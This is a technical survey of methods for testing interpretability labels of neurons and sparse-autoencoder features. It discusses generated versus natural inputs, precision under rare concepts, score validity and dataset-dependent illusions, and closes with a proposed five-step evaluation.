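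These findings matter for any test that compares generated sentences with corpus sentences. One of the two general features, number 3608, has a Neuronpedia label about tokens in mathematical expressions, but Kuznetsov and colleagues associate it with excessively complex writing. If a language model writes long-winded sentences about algebra, their style might activate the feature more than ordinary corpus text does, and the label would pass the test for the wrong reason. Puri and colleagues' Clarity score has this risk because it compares generated sentences with natural ones. The tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues and in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* compare machine-written text with other machine-written text, which should reduce the risk.

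The size of this effect for a typical unit is hard to estimate, because a classifier can be very accurate by relying on the features that differ most, even if most other features don't differ. A direct measurement would compare a unit's activations on pairs of passages with the same content, one written by a person and one by a model, where the unit's label fits both. Sen Sarma and colleagues made this comparison for photographs and generated images. It should be easier for text, because a model can rewrite a corpus passage while keeping the word that the label describes.

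### Length, position and wording

A test has to combine a unit's activations on all the tokens of a text into one number. Kuznetsov and colleagues add them up, Dugan and colleagues take the highest, and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* averages them. This choice determines how text length affects the result.

Suppose that a unit has an activation of 10 on one word that fits its label and 0.1 on every other token:

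| Text | Highest | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, including the word | 10 | 0.60 | 11.9 |
| 500 tokens, including the word | 10 | 0.12 | 59.9 |
| 500 tokens, without the word | 0.1 | 0.10 | 50.0 |

If a test sums a unit's activations across tokens, a long text without the word the unit is supposed to detect can score four times as high as a short sentence with it. If the test averages them, the word barely changes a long text's score. Taking the highest activation seems safer, though longer texts still give the unit more chances to activate for an unrelated reason. If that happens on one token in a thousand, it affects 2% of 20-token sentences and 39% of 500-token passages. Whichever rule a test uses, the generated texts and the controls should be about the same length.

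Kuznetsov and colleagues checked whether their features responded to superficial properties of the text, such as sentence length. One feature that detects text from recent OpenAI models and another that detects text from the Bloom family were very sensitive to sentence length, but most of the features important for their classifier were not.

A word's position in a test sentence matters because most language models process text from left to right, so a unit's activation on a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. The unit has no context for "Thursday" at the start of a sentence but has the whole sentence as context if the word comes at the end. In one early layer of Pythia-12B, Thompson and colleagues found a neuron that depended mostly on the last few tokens, while neurons in two later layers responded more to earlier text. Units in later layers may therefore be harder to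 test with short sentences.

Some units respond to a word's position. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, found a neuron that activates on the first word of every sentence. If the passages that activated it most strongly had sentences beginning with "The", someone might label it "the word 'the'". Generated sentences that also began with "The" would seem to confirm this label. Sentences with "the" in the middle would reveal the error, because the neuron would not activate on the word there.

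Unlike images, test sentences can repeat the words of the label. A sentence about magnets usually contains the word "magnet", which a language model can copy straight from the label. This favours units that respond to particular words over units that respond to a subject. Cardoso and colleagues describe both kinds. One feature activates on "syn" and similar spellings, so a sentence that contains the label's own word is a good test of it. Another activates throughout passages about the Marvel films, and a single sentence containing "Marvel" might not be enough to activate it.

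Test sentences that name the concept can also miss gaps in the label. A writer given the label "phrases that introduce examples" is unlikely to write "exmaple", so the test would not check whether the unit responds to that misspelling. A good set of test sentences would include some that describe the concept without naming it and some that use the same word in another sense.

### What can readers predict from text exemplars?

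Most tests of text units give a language model a label and have it predict activations, so the scores depend on the label as well as the exemplars. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, designed a test that leaves out the label. A language model sees five passages, four of which activate a feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The intruder is drawn from passages that activate other features, so it isn't simply text that activates nothing.

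In the text version of the test, passages are grouped by strength of activation, into tenths of the range, and accuracy is reported for each group. This is more informative than the standard forced-choice task for images, which used only the extremes. If accuracy is high for the strongest passages but falls to 20% for weaker ones, a label based on the strongest is unlikely to cover the rest.

As with images, readers can find the intruder among text passages by noticing what the other passages have in common. For example, one feature activates on only some instances of "self" in computer code. A reader could easily tell four passages with "self" from one without it, yet learn nothing about what distinguishes those instances from the rest. An intruder that also contained "self" would be much harder to spot and would directly test whether the reader knows which instances activate the feature.

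When the reader has a label instead of exemplars, the results vary widely. Dugan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a feature's label and had it sort 50 documents by how strongly they would activate the feature. Enough features reached a rank correlation of 0.7 to build an accurate detector from those features alone. By comparison, fewer than 1% of the labels that Bills and colleagues scored reached a correlation of 0.8. The tasks are very different, though, and sorting whole documents into rough groups is easier than predicting the activation on every token.

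For images, the central question was whether people learn more from natural references or from optimised ones. Borowski and colleagues' experiment would be easy to adapt to text. Readers would see nine corpus passages or nine optimised texts for a unit, then choose which of two new passages activates the unit more. Thompson and colleagues, Graham and colleagues, and Cardoso and colleagues did not run such a test. Their results show that optimised text activates units strongly and that people can often recognise the pattern when they already know what to look for.

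The vision result may not be a good guide for text, because optimised text uses the same vocabulary as the passages a reader would have to judge. Optimised text and corpus passages therefore differ less than feature visualizations and photographs do. On the other hand, corpus passages show a word in an ordinary sentence, which helps when a unit depends on context. An experiment should include both units that respond to single words and units that respond to whole passages, since the better kind of reference could easily differ between them.

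### Image and text units in the same model

Comparisons between vision and language usually involve different networks, units and ways of writing labels. Xu and colleagues avoided some of these differences by studying LLaVA 1.5, a language model that also accepts images. LLaVA turns an image into visual tokens and processes them with the same neurons that process text, so one neuron can respond to images, text or both.

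Researchers ran 23,000 images with detailed descriptions through the model and, for each of its 352,256 neurons, took the 50 examples that activated it most. They then counted how many visual tokens and how many text tokens had high activations in each example. If more than 80% of a neuron's examples fell into one category, they classified the neuron as clearly belonging to it.

| Category | Share of neurons |
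|---|---|
| Responds to visual tokens only | 5.4% |
| Responds to text tokens only | 14.2% |
| Responds to both | 5.5% |
| Responds strongly to neither | 5.7% |

The other 69% fall into no clear category. These shares depend on the thresholds, which differed for visual and text tokens. On a scale from 0 to 10, an example counted as visual if more than four visual tokens had an activation above 2, and as textual if more than two text tokens had an activation above 3. Neurons that respond only to images or only to text were most common in the early and middle layers, and neurons that respond to both were most common in the late layers.

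Neurons that respond to both images and text usually respond to the same thing in each. One activates on pictures of doughnuts and on the word "doughnuts", and another activates on pictures of zebras standing or walking and on verbs such as "standing". However, the text always described the image that the model had just processed, so a high activation on the word "doughnuts" could come partly from the picture. Running the same descriptions without their images would show how much comes from the text.

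Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o label 800 neurons of each main type, showing it either the examples that activated a neuron most strongly or random ones. They then scored how well the labels predicted activations, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Neurons | Labels from the strongest examples | Labels from random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Both | 0.235 | 0.175 |

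All of these scores are low, even though the test examples came from each neuron's 20 strongest. Choosing strong examples improved the labels much more for text neurons than for visual ones.

The results don't show that text neurons are easier to explain, because different models predicted the two kinds of activation. For text, GPT-4o predicted a value from 0 to 10 for every token. For images, another model outlined the objects that fit the label, and every visual token inside the outline got a 1 and every other token a 0. These binary predictions can't match activations that vary within an object. If six visual tokens have activations of 10, 4, 2, 0, 0 and 0, predictions from an outline around exactly the first three have a correlation of only 0.74 with the activations. Crude predictions could also explain why strong examples helped less for visual neurons, since they limit how much a better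 label can help.

The comparison within each type is safer, as is the finding that many neurons respond to only one kind of token. A neuron labeled "doughnuts" might activate on every picture of a doughnut and never on the word. The label would then have zero recall on generated sentences and possibly perfect recall on generated pictures. In a model that accepts both text and images, a label should include the kind of input it describes.

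## How can natural and generated inputs be combined in one test?

Researchers can use inputs generated from a label to measure recall, but these inputs don't show what else activates the unit, because a generator given the label "doughnuts" should produce only doughnuts. To find what a label omits, researchers have to collect inputs that activate the unit and measure the share that fit the label, which is the precision. A dataset can supply those inputs, but it gives a poor estimate of recall if it contains only a few doughnuts.

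A combined test therefore needs both sources. Its results also depend on how common the concept is.

### How frequency changes precision

Suppose that a unit activates on 90% of the inputs that fit its label and on 1% of all others. Its precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + q(1-\pi)}$$

where *r* is the recall (0.9), *q* is the share of other inputs that activate the unit (0.01), and *π* is the share of all inputs that fit the label. The unit behaves identically in every row of this table:

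| Share of inputs that fit | Precision | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 0.945 | 0.89 |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% | 0.945 | 0.89 |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 0.945 | 0.65 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 0.945 | 0.27 |

A test with equal numbers of generated inputs and controls would give the result in the first row. If the concept occurs in one natural input in a thousand, a million inputs include 1,000 that contain it, and 900 of those activate the unit. But 9,990 of the others activate it too. Someone who infers from an activation that a natural input contains a doughnut will therefore be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

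The AUC stays the same because it compares an input that fits the label with one that doesn't, pair by pair, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. (In the table, the unit is either on or off and ties count as half, so the AUC is (1 + *r* − *q*)/2.) A label can therefore have an excellent AUC and be nearly useless for interpreting the unit's activations on real data.

A small set of controls won't reveal the problem. To reach a precision of 50% in the last row, the unit would have to activate on fewer than about one in 1,100 of the other inputs. A unit that activates on 1% of those inputs would activate on none of 100 random controls in 37% of tests. Checking 50 natural inputs that activate the unit is much more efficient, since only about four of them would fit the explanation.

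### Which scores fall when a label is wrong?

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that 19 existing evaluation methods share a structure. Each has one list of the unit's activations and another that records which inputs fit the label, and computes a score from the two. This allowed them to test the scores themselves, using units whose correct label they knew or could estimate from labelled data. They altered the second list in two ways:

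- The missing labels test marks a random half of the fitting inputs as not fitting, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- The extra labels test marks random other inputs as fitting until the number of fitting inputs has doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad.

A good score should fall in both tests. The researchers counted a drop only if it was more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passed if it dropped for over 90% of units. They tested the scores on eight groups of units from vision and language models, as well as on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The table gives the share of real units for which each score dropped.

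| Score | Label too narrow | Label too broad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails |
| Mean activation difference (MAD) | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, half the inputs from the top | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |

Three other scores also passed: cosine similarity, one version of average precision, and intersection over union. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both fit the explanation and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

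AUC is insensitive to labels that are too narrow when the concept is rare. If one input in ten fits the label, putting half of the fitting inputs among the controls lowers a perfect unit's AUC by 0.026. If one in a thousand fits, the drop is only 0.0003. This insensitivity comes from the same property that kept the AUC constant in the frequency table.

This insensitivity helps when the fitting inputs come from a generator, because AUC and MAD hardly penalise a unit for responding to controls that happen to fit the label. Oikarinen and colleagues note this benefit but advise against relying on either score alone.

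The fifth row helps explain why the labels that Bills and colleagues scored highly had so many errors. Half of the passages they used for each neuron were chosen from those that activated it most strongly. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, this makes correlation more like precision, so labels that are too broad still score well.

Passing both tests doesn't make a score reliable. Cosine similarity passed both, but its ability to pick out the correct labels fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when the researchers added 1 to every activation of a group of units. Their paper's text gives different figures for this drop. The correlation was unaffected and was also the best score overall at picking out correct labels. However, most of those units were output units, and calculating the correlation requires someone to judge every input, including the many that don't activate the unit.

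An option that takes fewer resources is to measure recall on generated inputs and precision on natural ones, then combine them into F1, as Huang and colleagues did. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried averaging AUC with a reversed version that compares activating inputs with non-activating ones. This combination passed at every frequency they simulated. It did nearly as well on real units, although in one of the two groups tested, the combined score dropped for only 89% of units when the label was too narrow.

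### The same neuron on different datasets

Precision also depends on which dataset supplies the activating inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activate neurons in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each dataset alone would have suggested a clear label.

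Neuron 221 was not unusual. The researchers annotated 25 neurons, looking at ten sentences at a time without knowing whether they were the ones that activated the neuron most strongly or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in the top-activating sentences for 80% of the neurons, but in only 14% of the random selections. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

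Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns just as often for random directions, which mix all the neurons with arbitrary weights, as for individual neurons. There is no reason to expect a network to use such a direction, so a clear pattern among the inputs that activate a unit most strongly is weak evidence that the unit detects something. They suggest that BERT represents similar sentences with similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space of activations, which would explain why the pattern changes from one dataset to the next.

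Combining the datasets would only partly help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a varied corpus such as the Pile may avoid the illusion, but concedes that a neuron's strongest passages could still all come from one part of the corpus. In the BERT experiment, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped for only 38% of dataset pairs. In a combined corpus, one source would therefore often fill most of the top ten and hide the patterns found in the others. Measuring precision separately for each dataset avoids this.

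Generated sentences could also have exposed the mistake without a second dataset. If neuron 221 really responded to questions about songs, it should also respond to them in dialogue from a novel, which a language model could easily write.

### When neither the label nor the dataset contains the cause

The dataset and the label may both miss some inputs that activate a unit. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) deliberately created this situation by training 12 trojans into an image classifier. Trojans are hidden faults that make a network give a particular wrong answer when an image contains a trigger. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork.

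Searching ordinary photographs can't reveal a trigger, such as a smiley patch, that none of them contains. The researchers therefore tested nine methods that synthesise images from the network itself. They showed these images to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any method, and no method worked for the style triggers. Visualising hidden neurons that contribute to the wrong answer helped less than visualising the output unit, perhaps because several neurons detect the trigger together.

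The argument for synthesis is weaker for objects. The researchers made the fork a trigger by relabelling photographs that already contained forks, so someone looking through the photographs that most strongly activate the "cicada" output might have noticed the forks. The nine methods did not include this search, so the experiment doesn't show that synthesis would work better.

One of the best methods, SNAFUE, combined synthetic and natural inputs. It synthesised patches that made the network give the wrong answer, then searched for natural images that produced similar activity in the network, and kept those that also caused the wrong answer when pasted into a photograph. Casper and colleagues wanted natural images because a synthetic one may work through a hidden pattern rather than through what people see in it.

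Later methods did better. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry set a new record on the benchmark, and that two of the five entries identified all four additional secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Both of those entries compared the faulty network with a clean one, but someone checking an ordinary unit has no clean network to compare it with. Style triggers remained very hard to find.

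These experiments concern a network's answers rather than the labels of hidden units, but they suggest that a test of a label could usefully include a search for optimised inputs that activate the unit but don't fit the label. If SNAFUE's approach carries over to hidden units, natural inputs that resemble the optimised ones could then show whether the label has missed something that matters in practice.

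### A test in five steps

None of the studies above carried out all of these steps together:

1. Collect natural and generated inputs that fit the label. Huang and colleagues and Puri and colleagues used both sources. Choosing the natural inputs without looking at their activations is an inference from the "self" feature, whose label looked better than it was because of how the method picked sentences.
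2. Collect near misses from both sources, such as other breeds for the label "golden retriever". *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* supports this for generated images. Adding natural near misses is an inference, and it allows comparisons within each source.
3. Sample natural inputs at several levels of activation and record how many fit the label. The fall in people's accuracy below the top of the activation range supports this.
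4. Have someone who can't see the activations check that the generated inputs fit the label, and discard the ones that don't. Checks on generated text support this. For images it is an inference from labels that are hard to draw.
5. Report recall for each source and precision for each level and dataset. The results for single scores and for BERT support reporting more than one number, but keeping them all separate is an inference.

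Step 3 needs to weight each level by its size. Suppose that 10,000 natural inputs activate a unit. The label fits 95% of the 100 that activate it most strongly, 60% of the next 900 and 5% of the remaining 9,000. Checking 50 inputs from each level and averaging the three results gives a precision of 53%. Weighting the results by level size gives 11%, the correct figure for all 10,000 inputs.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) provides the best evidence for step 4. The study used GPT-4.1-mini to write passages similar to those that activate a feature. Human raters then compared new passages with the originals, without knowing where the new ones came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. Poor generation was therefore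 seldom the cause of the failures, although raters could easily overlook a condition the feature depends on, such as the word "on" before a day of the week.

### What disagreements between the scores would mean

| Result | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| Low recall on both sources, high precision | The label is too broad, or the unit is inconsistent |
| High recall on both sources, low precision | The label is too narrow, the unit also responds to something else, or the concept is rare |
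| High recall on natural inputs, low on generated ones | The generated inputs are unrepresentative, or the unit responds less to generated inputs |
| Low recall on natural inputs, high on generated ones | The unit responds only to typical or prominent examples |
| High AUC with random controls, about 0.5 with near misses | The label is too narrow |
| High precision only at the top of the activation range | The label describes only the strongest inputs |
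| High precision on only one dataset | The label describes a pattern specific to that dataset |

Some of these interpretations have real examples. One for the second row is the neuron whose label is about names like "Bryson". Most of the other interpretations are inferences, and several results have more than one possible cause.

When recall is high and precision is low, the activating inputs that don't fit the label usually show why. If a unit labelled "dogs" also activates on cats, the label should be broader. If it also activates on school buses, it needs a second label. If the unit activates only weakly on the inputs that don't fit, and they have nothing in common, this may be background activity, and a higher threshold for counting the unit as active would raise the precision.

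If recall is lower on generated inputs, the near misses can help find the cause. If the AUC within the generated set is high, the unit probably responds less to all generated inputs. If the AUC is low within the generated set but high within the natural set, the generator has probably failed to reproduce what the unit responds to. With 50 inputs from each source and a recall of about 0.9, however, a gap in recall of up to about 0.12 between the sources could be due to chance.

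Low recall on both sources is harder to interpret, because a better label might fix it or the unit might be inconsistent. Tian and colleagues' method can distinguish these cases because it doesn't use a label. It gives a language model only 15 passages that activate the feature, and the model writes ten similar ones. If the unit activates on these but not on inputs generated from the label, the problem is the label. If it activates on neither, rewording the label probably won't help. Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.
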